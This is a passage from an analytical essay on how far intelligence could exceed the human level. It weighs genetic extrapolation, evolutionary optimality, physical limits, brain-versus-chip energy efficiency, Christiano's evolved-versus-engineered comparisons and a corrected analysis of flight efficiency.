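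The number of favourable copies a person has then behaves like the number of heads in 2*N* tosses of a fair coin. The average is *N*. Each toss contributes ½ × ½ = ¼ to the variance, so the variance is 2*N* × ¼ = *N*/2 and the standard deviation is √(*N*/2). The best possible genotype has all 2*N* favourable copies, which is *N* more than average. In standard deviations, that is

*N* / √(*N*/2) = √(2*N*).

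For *N* = 1,000 the answer is about 45 genetic standard deviations, which leave out differences due to upbringing and luck. If genes account for half the variance in test scores, this equals about 32 ordinary standard deviations, or more than 470 IQ points.

Nobody has ever come close to this, but that isn't evidence of a ceiling, because the chance of getting all 2,000 favourable copies at random is about 1 in 10^602. The most extreme of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be only about 6.7 standard deviations above the average.

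The physicist Stephen Hsu makes this argument in detail in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). He estimates that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, which would put the best genotype roughly 100 standard deviations above the mean. This calculation leaves out how common each variant is. If a fraction *q* of all copies are favourable, the best genotype is √(2*N*(1 − *q*)/*q*) standard deviations above the mean, where *N* is the number of variants. With 10,000 variants, that is 141 when *q* is 0.5 but only 47 when *q* is 0.9, and Hsu himself thinks the unfavourable versions are mostly the rare ones. His estimate of 10,000 is also uncertain, because the signal he looked for in his data was smaller than the noise.

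Breeders have shown that selection can take a trait far beyond its original range. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content, the high-oil and low-oil strains of one maize population differ by about 32 times the original population's standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay almost one a day. But such progress can reach a limit. A hen's body needs about 25 hours to make an egg, so no combination of existing genetic variants will produce a hen that lays ten a day.

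A linear extrapolation for intelligence probably fails long before 45 standard deviations, partly because variants interact. If two variants both relieve the same bottleneck, a person with both gains little more than a person with one. Hsu argues that such interactions contribute little to the differences between ordinary people, since few people have any particular pair of rare variants. This may be right, but it is a poor guide to a genotype that combines thousands of favourable variants no living person has together.

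A slight bend in the line makes a large difference this far out. Suppose that someone whose genes should put them *x* standard deviations above average actually reaches *x* − 0.01*x*². At 3 standard deviations the loss is 0.09, which researchers would hardly notice, but at 45 it is about 20. If the bend is twice as strong, the loss at 3 is only 0.18, but a genotype that should reach 45 reaches only 4.5. The highest level any genotype could then reach is 12.5, at *x* = 25.

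Variants that raise test scores can also have harmful side effects. One variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but makes childhood diarrhoea less common and may protect the developing brain. A person can live with a few such trade-offs, but someone with every variant that raises test scores would have all their side effects at once and might not survive. Algernon's Law suggests that variants still at a frequency of 50 per cent after thousands of generations are especially likely to have such drawbacks.

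The IQ scale also has a limit, because it only ranks people against one another. The hardest tests can distinguish scores only up to about 4 or 5 standard deviations above average. A score 45 standard deviations above average would mean something like "one person in 10^442", and we could not infer from that what such a person could do.

I would trust the model for a few standard deviations beyond the best living people, but not much further. That would still be a large gain in ability. Hsu puts the mathematician John von Neumann at perhaps 6 standard deviations above average, and thinks some possible genotypes are as far above von Neumann as he was above an ordinary person. There is also little sign that extra ability stops being useful at the top of the human range. In one long study of children who scored in the top 1 per cent at age 13, those in the top 1 in 10,000 later earned more doctorates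 and patents than the rest.

### Why evolution has not already made the improvement

If better brains are possible, why don't people already have them? Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this question into a method for judging proposals to improve human beings. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, ask why, if a proposed change would be beneficial, we have not already evolved to be that way. They think there are three kinds of good answer.

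One reason it may be possible to improve on the human brain is that the trade-offs that shaped it have changed. Many people now have plenty of food and can have a caesarean section, so a treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy could be good for them even though it would have been bad for their ancestors. The demands on the brain have changed too. A forager had to keep watching for predators, while an accountant would benefit from noticing less of their surroundings while working.

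Evolution may also have been unable to make the change. It could hardly have put silicon chips in the brain. It can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even if a large one would make them better. Sometimes it hasn't had enough time. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, most of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

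The remaining answer is that evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which is often not what people want. Someone might want a much better memory or a gift for mathematics, but these traits may never have helped anyone raise more children.

Some proposals fail the test, such as using drugs like modafinil to stay awake. Sleep has functions besides saving energy that researchers don't understand, so nobody can yet say what people would lose by sleeping less.

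The challenge is a good reason to doubt simple improvements that evolution could easily have tried, such as slightly more of some chemical in the brain. It is a much weaker objection to machines, because evolution never had their materials. But Bostrom and colleagues caution that the lack of a material is a sufficient answer only if evolution couldn't have achieved the same result in another way. Neurons can do arithmetic, for example, so the lack of silicon doesn't explain why people are so bad at long division, which our ancestors probably never needed.

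### Whether humans could already be near the top

A more serious objection to the headroom claim is that intelligence may have a maximum. Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measures it on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is an average over all possible environments, weighted towards simpler ones. AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, has the highest score.

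Hutter illustrates the idea with games. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, nobody could be more intelligent than a player who never makes a mistake, and many children manage that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to work out every line of play to the end, but no computer that people could build would finish the calculation. Players in a chess world could therefore get closer to the maximum without reaching it. Hutter doubts that people are already near the maximum in the real world, but says he can't rule it out.

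Even if intelligence has a maximum, that maximum could be far above the human level. There is a limit to how well chess can be played, yet computers now easily beat every human player. Scores on a bounded scale can also mislead. Hutter points out that replacing a score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*) turns 0.9 into 10 and 0.999 into 1,000 without changing how anybody plays. The same difference can look tiny on one scale and enormous on the other, so it is better judged by what the better player can do. He also notes that a very small advantage may decide who wins, as it does in a sprint.

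Walsh expects machines to surpass humans but doubts that there will be a runaway increase in their intelligence. He says there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, and little reason to think the limit is far above it. That seems too even-handed. Machines can be far larger than the brain, use far more power and send signals far faster, and it would be surprising if none of this helped them think.

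In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. On this view, other minds could be faster or have more memory, but none could grasp an idea that humans could never understand. If he is right, when our ancestors became universal explainers, they crossed the threshold for a technological civilisation and also reached the limit of what any mind can understand.

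The theory of computing supports his view. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows simple rules and has unlimited memory. Fox (2024) explains in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that physicists have good reason to think no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine can't. A person with enough time and paper can do whatever a Turing machine does, so if they are right, no machine could compute anything that such a person couldn't.

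But nobody has unlimited time. An ordinary computer can do a calculation of 10^15 steps in a few days at most. A person doing one step every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years. An explanation can also be too long to take in. At 10 bits per second, reading a trillion-bit explanation would take a person more than 3,000 years. Even a cheap pocket computer is universal, given enough memory, but computers still differ in capability.

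Deutsch can answer that people will use computers to make up for their lack of speed and memory. They will, but the computers will then be doing the part that people can't. He may be right that no idea is permanently beyond human understanding, although a person can carry out every step of a calculation without understanding it. Even if he is right, a mind that needed a week to understand what would take people a million years would be far more capable in every practical way.

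### When the world is the bottleneck

A mind could also be extremely intelligent and still achieve little more than people do, because the world won't cooperate. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

*d* × log₂(largest tolerable error / error at the start).

If errors double every two days (*d* = 2), measurements a million times more accurate would extend a weather forecast by only about 40 days. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow faster than this, and the limit on forecasts is probably about two weeks however good the instruments are.

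Some problems can't be solved by any amount of intelligence because the necessary information doesn't exist. If somebody encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message, uses the key once and destroys it, the text can't be recovered. Hutter argues more generally that a mind that runs faster than its surroundings has more time to think about each observation, but that there may be a limit to how much it can learn from a few observations.

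Experiments also take time. If a fraction *w* of a research project consists of waiting for results, and thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*)

times faster. If waiting takes up 20 per cent of the time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only five times faster. A drug that is meant to slow ageing may need a trial of many years, whoever designs it.

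These limits are real, but humans are rarely up against them. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and Einstein explained it in 1915 with a new theory of gravity, not with better measurements of the planet. For more than fifty years, the missing part had been the idea. A better mind can also get more from each experiment. Someone who tests a million possible explanations one at a time will need about 500,000 tests on average. If each test can rule out half of the remaining explanations, 20 are enough. (In practice it's often hard to find such a test, and finding it takes intelligence.)

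People can also control some systems they can't predict. Nobody can say exactly who will catch measles next year, but vaccination still prevents most cases. In mathematics and much of software, an experiment is usually just another calculation, so there is little wait for results. There is probably a fairly low limit to how good some kinds of forecasting can get, and a much higher limit for invention.

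### How to measure the distance to the ceiling

On some problems researchers can compute the best possible result and compare people with it. A simple measure is

(human score − chance score) / (best possible score − chance score).

Suppose people answer 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would get 50 per cent. If the best use of the available information would get 85 per cent, people achieve 86 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing. If it would get 99 per cent, they achieve only 61 per cent.

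Humans do very well on some such problems. When people draw the shortest route they can find through ten or twenty dots, it is usually within a few per cent of the best one. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games of checkers in more than forty years. Computers have since solved checkers completely, as Yampolskiy mentions, so no mind could play better than the solution, and Tinsley can't have played much worse.

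Humans fall further short of perfect play in chess endgames. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves, which no human player would find. Even king and queen against king and rook, where perfect play captures the rook or gives mate within 31 moves, can be too hard for a strong player. In the 1970s the American champion Walter Browne failed to win it in 50 moves against a computer that defended perfectly. He studied the ending, tried again, and won on the fiftieth move.

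The problems whose optimum we can compute tend to be small, and people may do well on them for that reason. It would therefore be most informative to measure how far people fall short of the optimum as the problems grow. If people with plenty of time, pen and paper stayed within a few per cent of it on a wide range of problems, chosen in advance and including large ones, that would be strong evidence that the ceiling on ability is close to the human level. If the gap kept growing with the size of the problem, the ceiling would be well above us, at least for that kind of work. Nobody can compute the optimum for running a company or inventing a theory of gravity, so the only direct test for such tasks is to find or build a mind that does them better.

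## How evolved and engineered designs are compared

Nobody has built the best possible mind to compare with a human one, but evolution and engineers have both produced designs for many other tasks, such as flying, pumping blood and detecting light. If the engineered designs are often far better, the human brain is probably far from the best possible too. But a much better mind may be hard to build if engineers struggle even to match evolved designs.

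These two outcomes are not equally informative. Let *E* be the performance of the best evolved design, *G* that of the best engineered one, and *L* the physical limit. Since *G* can't exceed *L*,

*L*/*E* ≥ *G*/*E*.

If engineers do a thousand times better than any animal, evolution fell short of the limit by at least a factor of a thousand. A result a thousand times worse than evolution's doesn't show how close evolution came to the limit, since both may be far below it.

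### The AI Impacts project

The research group AI Impacts planned to make such comparisons systematically. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidate problems, from jumping to liver function, and asks five questions about each:

1. How long do engineers take to reach half of evolution's best performance, and then to match, double and triple it?
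2. What does their progress look like around the point where they catch up?
3. How efficient are the first machines that match evolution, per unit of energy or mass?
4. How much longer do engineers take to build a machine that is also more efficient?
5. How similar is the first equally good machine to the evolved design?

If the answers were similar across very different problems, they would probably hold for intelligence too. For example, if engineers usually went from half to double evolution's performance within a few years, we should expect AI to pass through the human range quickly.

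The project did not get far enough to show whether such patterns exist. The AI Impacts index lists twelve case studies, all of them about flight. AI Impacts (2020) compared two animals and ten machines and found that which did best depends on the measure. *Flights of wonder* first concluded that evolution had mostly done better, but in 2022 the group added one aircraft, which reversed the result on one of the two measures.

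### Christiano's table

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a rougher comparison that covers more problems. It mattered for Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, which she wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* says that Open Philanthropy looked at examples of evolved and designed systems, and at comparisons between AI systems and animals, then assumed that a human-level AI would need ten times as many operations per second as a brain.

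The first three columns below give Christiano's table, in orders of magnitude relative to the evolved design. The last column gives what his notes support.

| Device | Measure | His entry | What his notes support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 3 worse | 2 to 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 1–2 worse | Less than 1.5 worse |
| Solar panel | Share of sunlight captured | 1 better | "A little bit" better, with no figure |
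| Solar panel | Payback period | 4 worse | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Payback period | 2 worse | 3 worse |
| V100 graphics chip | Operations per watt | 1–2 worse | 2.5 worse, reduced to 1.5 |
| V100 graphics chip | Energy to manufacture | 4 worse | 6 worse, reduced to 5 |
| Photodetector | Performance for the power used | 3–4 worse | 4 to 5 worse, reduced to about 3 |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 2 worse | No calculation |

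The payback period is how long a device must run to capture or store as much energy as it took to make. Christiano concludes that human artefacts are typically two to three orders of magnitude less efficient than their evolved counterparts, and their manufacturing costs differ by a further two to four orders of magnitude. He calls the gap surprisingly small and consistent.

The dialysis row shows how he worked. A machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient needs it for about 10 of the 168 hours in a week, so it uses about 170 watts on average. The body runs on about 80 watts, and the kidneys are about 0.5 per cent of its mass, so he guesses that they use half a watt. The machine therefore uses 170/0.5 = 340 times as much energy as the kidneys, a difference of about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

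The guess about the kidneys is wrong because they use far more energy than their weight suggests. They take roughly 8 per cent of a resting body's oxygen, which implies about 6 watts and lowers the ratio to about 27. But ordinary dialysis does only about a tenth of the filtering that healthy kidneys do, so for the same amount of filtering the machine is about 270 times less efficient, which is close to Christiano's original figure. The estimate holds up only because two large errors cancel, which is a good reason not to trust any row to better than a factor of ten.

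Christiano makes errors elsewhere. For the energy needed to make chips, he argues for a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude but enters 4 in the table. For energy storage, he compares plants that turn electricity into liquefied methane with a liver that turns sugar into fat. The plants take about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to build them, and the liver takes about 12. That is a factor of 1,700, or about 3 orders of magnitude, but he enters 2. He also gives the area of a solar panel with sixty cells, each 156 millimetres square, as 10 square metres, when it is 60 × 0.156² ≈ 1.5 square metres. With the correct area, an 18-kilogram panel is about 350 times as heavy as the same area of rice leaves, rather than 50 times.

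Christiano's method also exaggerates some gaps, because it converts prices into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the price of a solar panel covers wages and profits as well as energy. Assuming a dollar per watt and five hours of full sun a day, he gets a payback period of 4,000 days, compared with half a day for the fastest-growing water plants. Direct estimates of the energy used to make a panel put the payback period at around a year, which reduces the gap from about 8,000 times to about 700.

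### A current chip against the brain

The row about graphics chips is the most relevant to minds, and also the most out of date. By Christiano's figures, Nvidia's V100, launched in 2017, does about 50 trillion operations per second on 300 watts, or 1.7 × 10^11 per joule. He estimates that the brain does up to 10^15 per second on 20 watts, or up to 5 × 10^13 per joule, which is 300 times as many as the V100.

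*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives about 4 × 10^12 operations per joule for Nvidia's 2024 B200 chip, using 16-bit numbers. On the same estimate of the brain's efficiency, the brain's advantage has shrunk to a factor of about 12. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip, using less precise 4-bit numbers, reaches about 2.5 × 10^13, half the brain's figure. These are the manufacturer's peak rates, and they count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Sharma assumes 10^12 operations per joule for real work, after losses to cooling, idle time and moving data.

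The brain's rate is much less certain. Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, as described by Astral Codex Ten, put it between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. The middle of this range assumes about 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons), about one signal per second at each, and one operation per signal. Sharma explains that estimates rise if they also include the processing inside a neuron's branches and the slower chemical signals. The choice of estimate determines whether the brain or the computer comes out ahead.

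| Brain's operations per second | Against a chip in real work (10^12 per joule) | Against Rubin's peak (2.5 × 10^13 per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Chip 2 times better | Chip 50 times better |
| 10^15 | Brain 50 times better | Brain 2 times better |
| 10^17 | Brain 5,000 times better | Brain 200 times better |

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, call brains by far the most energy-efficient computers known. But they say it may be impossible to know exactly how efficient the brain is until researchers define a biological equivalent of a computer operation. Until then, the claim that brains are the most efficient can't be based on operations per watt.

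Another approach is to compare the energy that brains and machines use for the same task. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, takes a person who speaks 200 words a minute with a 20-watt brain, which comes to 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on current chips used less than this. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a wider range for language models, 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, where a token is a word or part of one. At Olin-Ammentorp's two tokens per word, that is 0.7 to 14 joules, so people and machines use roughly the same amount. (A model that works through a long hidden chain of reasoning before it answers uses much more per word that anybody reads.)

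The models achieve this only because each chip serves many users at once. If loading the model's parameters from memory takes *k* joules and each token takes another *m* joules of computing, then a chip that produces tokens for *b* users together spends

*m* + *k*/*b*

joules per token. Suppose that *m* is 0.5 and *k* is 20. A single user would cost 20.5 joules per token, but a hundred users would cost only 0.7 each. A brain serves one person and needs no such sharing. Olin-Ammentorp also estimates that it stores 200 to 2,000 times as much as the largest of 170 AI chips, and learns far more cheaply. Twenty-five years of human life, counting the whole body, take about as much energy as training a fairly small language model with 10 billion parameters.

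### Efficiency and capability

Most of these measures concern efficiency, or performance per unit of energy, mass or cost, whereas the headroom claim is about what a system can do at all. A system that performs *η* operations per joule on a supply of *P* watts does *ηP* operations per second. *P* is about 20 for a brain and can be many millions for a machine, so a machine can be less efficient than a brain and still do more operations per second.

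If a data centre draws 100 megawatts and 77 megawatts reach the chips after cooling losses, it does 7.7 × 10^19 operations per second at Sharma's 10^12 operations per joule. This is the same rate as 77,000 brains doing 10^15 operations per second each, although each of the data centre's operations takes 50 times as much energy as a brain's. If a brain does 10^17 operations per second, the data centre still matches 770 brains. These figures would be the same even if the brain were proved to be as efficient as physics allows.

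The electricity doesn't have to be expensive either. A machine that did a person's work with 10,000 times the power of a brain would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $10 an hour at the price Christiano uses. Energy limits civilisation as a whole, but Sharma's estimates suggest that the limit is far off. By those estimates, the world's data centres in 2024 could do AI work equivalent to that of 10^5 to 10^7 brains, while humanity's whole energy supply could power the equivalent of 10^8 to 10^10.

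More operations don't guarantee more intelligence. In Walsh's example, a dog that thought faster still wouldn't learn to play chess. The calculation shows only that machines aren't limited to the brain's efficiency.

Chiel and colleagues mention an estimate that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The estimate is based on a project that simulated mouse brain tissue in biological detail, so it applies to copying how a brain works. Doing what a brain does may take a very different amount of energy, since a machine can do some of the same tasks without simulating neurons, as a pocket calculator does when it adds numbers.

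Efficiency does limit capability when a machine has to be small or carry its own power. Olin-Ammentorp points out that before drones, aircraft couldn't replace a carrier pigeon for delivering a small parcel. Likewise, a robot the size of a crow may need a brain almost as efficient as a crow's, but a machine that designs drugs can stay in a warehouse.

### Whether evolution finds near-optimal designs

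*Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* discusses a claim by Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, that evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs, which cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. His examples are eyes that detect single photons, cells that compute with almost as little energy as physics allows, and the brain.

The eye is Christiano's best example. A rod, the cell that people use to see in dim light, can respond to a single photon, and no detector can respond to less. But most of the photons that enter the eye never trigger a rod, while the best superconducting detectors register more than nine in ten, though they have to be kept within a few degrees of absolute zero. The eye still performs very well for the power it uses. In Christiano's comparison, a digital camera from 2003 was about a thousand times worse on this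 measure. Neither result measures the ability to see further, for which a large telescope collects over a million times as much light as a pupil does.

For cells, the relevant limit is Landauer's, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) notes that a human cell runs on a few picowatts, enough for a modern AI chip to do only a few operations per second. Christopher Kempes and colleagues calculated in 2017 that cells use only about ten times the Landauer limit when they assemble proteins, so Cannell seems to be right about this kind of work.

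Brains are not necessarily as close to the physical limit. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated from the eyes of blowflies that sending one bit across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. That is around 300,000 times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. There may be good reasons for the gap, since sending a bit reliably over a distance is harder than erasing one, but it leaves room for a better way of sending signals.

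*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) reaches a very different result, that the brain uses only 1.26 times as much energy for computing and communication as the Landauer limit requires. It assumes 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second, about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and 128 bits erased per operation. With 10^15 operations per second, the same calculation gives almost 8,000 times the limit.

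Estimates for computers depend just as much on what one counts. *Photons = Tokens* puts AI hardware at 10^19 to 10^20 times the limit because it compares the energy for producing a token with the energy for erasing the dozen or so bits that identify it. It gives a factor of 10^3 to 10^6 for a single logic gate. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) rightly insists that such comparisons are meaningful only if people state what they are counting.

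Photosynthesis is the best example against Cannell. Crops typically store about 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, and the theoretical maximum for their chemistry is around 5 or 6 per cent. Commercial solar panels capture more than 20 per cent. Plants store their energy chemically, so a fair comparison should include the energy lost in storing the panels' electricity as fuel. Christiano puts this step at about 40 per cent efficient, which leaves 8 per cent, still more than plants achieve.

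Part of the problem is an enzyme called rubisco, which captures carbon dioxide but often takes up oxygen instead. It evolved when the air contained almost no oxygen, and plants have never replaced it. Engineers have made poplars grow faster in a greenhouse by adding genes from pumpkins and green algae, which suggests that the trees were not already growing as fast as they could. But the greenhouse protected them from drought and pests, and fast growth could be a disadvantage in a forest.

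*Is optimization a good metaphor of evolution?* objects more generally that evolution, unlike a search of all possible designs, depends on its history, and that people who call a brain optimal often don't specify what it optimises. A Pareto-optimal brain would also leave more room for improvement than the term suggests, because it could be optimal only within limits on size, power and materials that machines don't share.

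### Objections to the method

The choice of measure can decide the result. *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, a satire, ranks aircraft by how often they flap their wings and concludes that they are no threat to birds. Christiano's table has a milder form of the same weakness, because it has no row comparing how much cargo aircraft and birds can carry, or how many digits computers and people can multiply in ten seconds. In that time, most people can manage two-digit numbers at best, while an ordinary computer can multiply numbers with hundreds of millions of digits.

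Artificial organs are also an odd guide to AI. An artificial heart has to fit inside a chest and do exactly what the original did, whereas an AI built to do physics, like a calculator, only has to do its task well.

Evolved bodies have to do many things besides the task being compared. Gavin Taylor, who has worked on designs inspired by biology, lists some of them in a comment on *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (AI Impacts, 2019). Many organisms build and copy themselves, mostly from materials and energy they gather on their own, and their chemistry has to work at ordinary temperatures. A leaf grows from a seed and repairs some of its own damage, while a solar panel needs mines, a factory and somebody to replace it. These extra demands make outperforming an evolved design less impressive as engineering, but they matter less for the headroom claim, because an engineered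 mind doesn't have to grow itself either.

The sample is small, and the way Christiano found his cases may explain why the gaps look so similar. He points out that for many organs, a machine a hundred times less efficient would be useless to a patient, so nobody invests in one. The table therefore omits these organs, and it also omits tasks like multiplication, where machines win by a huge margin. With the largest wins and losses left out, the remaining gaps are bound to look consistent.

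A constant gap would make sense if evolution and engineers were both far from the limits, so that how well each did depended mainly on how much it had searched. The gap should then be the same across many problems at any given date, and shrink at a similar pace in all of them. Christiano's figures suggest that the gap for computers shrank quickly. A Celeron processor from 2000 did about 2.5 × 10^7 operations per joule, two million times fewer than his estimate for the brain. The V100 reduced that factor to 300 within two decades. Dialysis machines surely didn't improve several thousandfold in the same period.

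In a comment that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph makes a related criticism of Cotra's forecast. Most of the comparisons with kidneys, leaves and chips had little to do with how good machine-learning methods were in 2020, and would have given much the same estimate of those methods twenty years earlier or later. This is a strong objection to using the table to forecast a date. It is a weaker objection to using such comparisons to judge how much room for improvement there is, since physical limits don't change.

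### The argument from birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws a different lesson from flight. He argues that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that human-level AI is hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work.

Even if a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain were enough for human-level intelligence, evolution would not have produced it, because an animal with such a brain would need ten times the energy to run it and would be unlikely to survive birth. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, because we would see small, intricate brains whether or not a cruder design would work.

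Bird flight was just as mysterious before the first aeroplanes. People didn't understand how birds soared or kept their balance, but engineers didn't need to copy most of what birds did. Kokotajlo guessed that the important variable was engine power per unit of weight. He then had an assistant collect data on old engines, which showed that powered flight arrived around the time engines matched bird muscles on this measure. With enough spare power, even a clumsy design can fly. He thinks computing power may make up for clumsy designs in AI in the same way.

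Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence and wants to know whether flight is typical. One successful case is easy to find among many inventions, though it helps that he made his guess before seeing the data. He also accepts that an argument from some property of the brain can work if it shows that AI needs the property and that engineers won't find it soon. Learning from few examples could be such a property. But a list of things that brains do and computers don't, however long, isn't a reason to expect a low ceiling.

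### Which results would support the headroom claim

A fair comparison needs measures chosen before anyone sees the results, and it must separate capability from efficiency.

| Result across many problems | What it would mean for the headroom claim |
|---|---|
| Engineers pass evolution in capability by a factor of ten or more, and keep improving. | It supports the claim. |
| They also win per unit of energy or mass. | It supports the claim more strongly, because even a machine as small and frugal as a brain could probably be much better. |
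| They win in capability but lose in efficiency. | It supports the claim for large machines and leaves it open for biological brains and small robots. |
| They stay near evolution's level of capability for decades, despite having far more power and money. | It weakens the claim. |
| Evolved designs are within a small factor of a physical limit on capability itself. | It weakens the claim considerably, if it also happens where size and power are unrestricted. |

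If an engineered design is worse than an evolved one only in efficiency, that should hardly count against headroom, because we would expect engineers with plenty of energy to use it less efficiently. The capabilities to compare are speed, load, height and range for flight, and detection range and resolution for sonar.

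## Flight in animals and aircraft

AI Impacts measured only efficiency in its case studies of flight, and its main result, that engineers beat evolution by two orders of magnitude, is based on a mistake. The corrected figures show that the best aircraft and the best bird are about equally efficient. The large differences are in capability, since aircraft fly much faster and carry much heavier loads, while insects can do far more than aircraft of their size.

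### Two measures of efficiency

AI Impacts (2020) scored each flier by the distance it covers per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule. It also multiplied that distance by the flier's mass to give a second score, in kilogram-metres per joule.

| Flier | Mass | Distance per energy (m/kJ) | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.6 g | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 |
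| Wandering albatross | 5.9–12.7 kg | 240 | 1.4–3.0 |
| Wright Flyer, the first successful aeroplane (1903) | 274–338 kg | 0.08–0.18 | 0.022–0.061 |
| Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered aircraft (1979) | 100 kg | 2.0–4.6 | 0.19–0.46 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 184–397 tonnes | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone | 75 kg | 1,490 | 111.7 |

Some of these figures are little better than guesses. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) takes its figure for the energy used in flapping from another species of butterfly, and its estimates depend heavily on whether a monarch soars for 50 or 85 per cent of its flight. The fuel consumption in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) comes from a 1904 newspaper article. Fernandez didn't know how hard the pilot of the Gossamer Albatross had pedalled across the English Channel, so *Energy efficiency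 of MacCready Gossamer Albatross* (2020) assumes a power output between 200 watts, which a good amateur can keep up for hours, and 318 watts, based on a stage winner in the Tour de France.

### What level flight costs

A simple formula from physics can check all these scores. In steady level flight, the lift *L* equals the flier's weight *mg*, and the forward thrust equals the drag *D*. Moving a distance *d* against the drag takes *Dd* of work. If a fraction *η* of the energy the flier uses becomes forward thrust, it uses *Dd*/*η*. Therefore

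mass × distance / energy = *md* / (*Dd*/*η*) = *ηm*/*D* = *η*(*L*/*D*)/*g*.

*L*/*D* is the lift-to-drag ratio, which also measures how well something glides. With its engines off, an airliner with a ratio of 20 sinks one metre for every 20 metres it moves forward. The University of British Columbia's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* derives the same result from this, since in level flight the engines only have to make up for the height a glider would lose.

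Mass doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a heavy flier isn't at a disadvantage on this measure, but it flies much less far per unit of energy, a distance equal to *η*(*L*/*D*)/(*mg*). A 747 halfway between its empty and maximum weights is about 480 million times as heavy as a monarch butterfly, and the monarch flies about 170 million times as far per kilojoule. According to *Flights of wonder*, a monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. This is mostly because it weighs only 0.6 grams. For its weight, it is about a third as efficient as the airliner.

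The physicist David MacKay, in a chapter that appears as Life Itself's *Planes II*, gives an early 747 a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 and its engines an efficiency of about a third. The formula then gives

(1/3 × 18) / 9.81 = 0.61 kg·m/J.

This is exactly the middle of AI Impacts' range for the 747. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400*, got there by a different route, from fuel consumption of 10.77 kilograms per kilometre. The exact match is partly luck, because he didn't know how heavy the aircraft was when it burned fuel at that rate. But a third calculation agrees. University of British Columbia's *Air Transport* gives a 747-400 a range of 13,450 kilometres on 200,000 litres of fuel, with an average mass of 325 tonnes. At 36 megajoules per litre, that also comes to 0.61. (The page itself arrives at a slightly worse figure, equivalent to 0.56, which its own inputs don't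 support.)

The formula also limits how high a score can be. *η* can't be more than 1, and MacKay gives lift-to-drag ratios of 12 for a common tern, 17 for an Airbus A320 and 20 for an albatross. The best gliders reach about 70, so even a glider with a perfect motor would score only about 7. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), the original version of the comparison, found that every flier's score fell within two orders of magnitude, and suggested that this band was "natural for some reason". This is probably because neither the efficiency of propulsion nor the lift-to-drag ratio varies much among reasonably good fliers.

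### The aircraft that seemed to beat every bird

In that original version, the albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the 747, the best machine in the comparison. The Zephyr reversed this result in 2022 with a score of 111.7, about fifty times the albatross's. But that score is impossible for powered level flight, because the formula would require *η*(*L*/*D*) to be about 1,100. Even with a perfectly efficient motor and propeller, the Zephyr would need a lift-to-drag ratio more than fifty times an albatross's.

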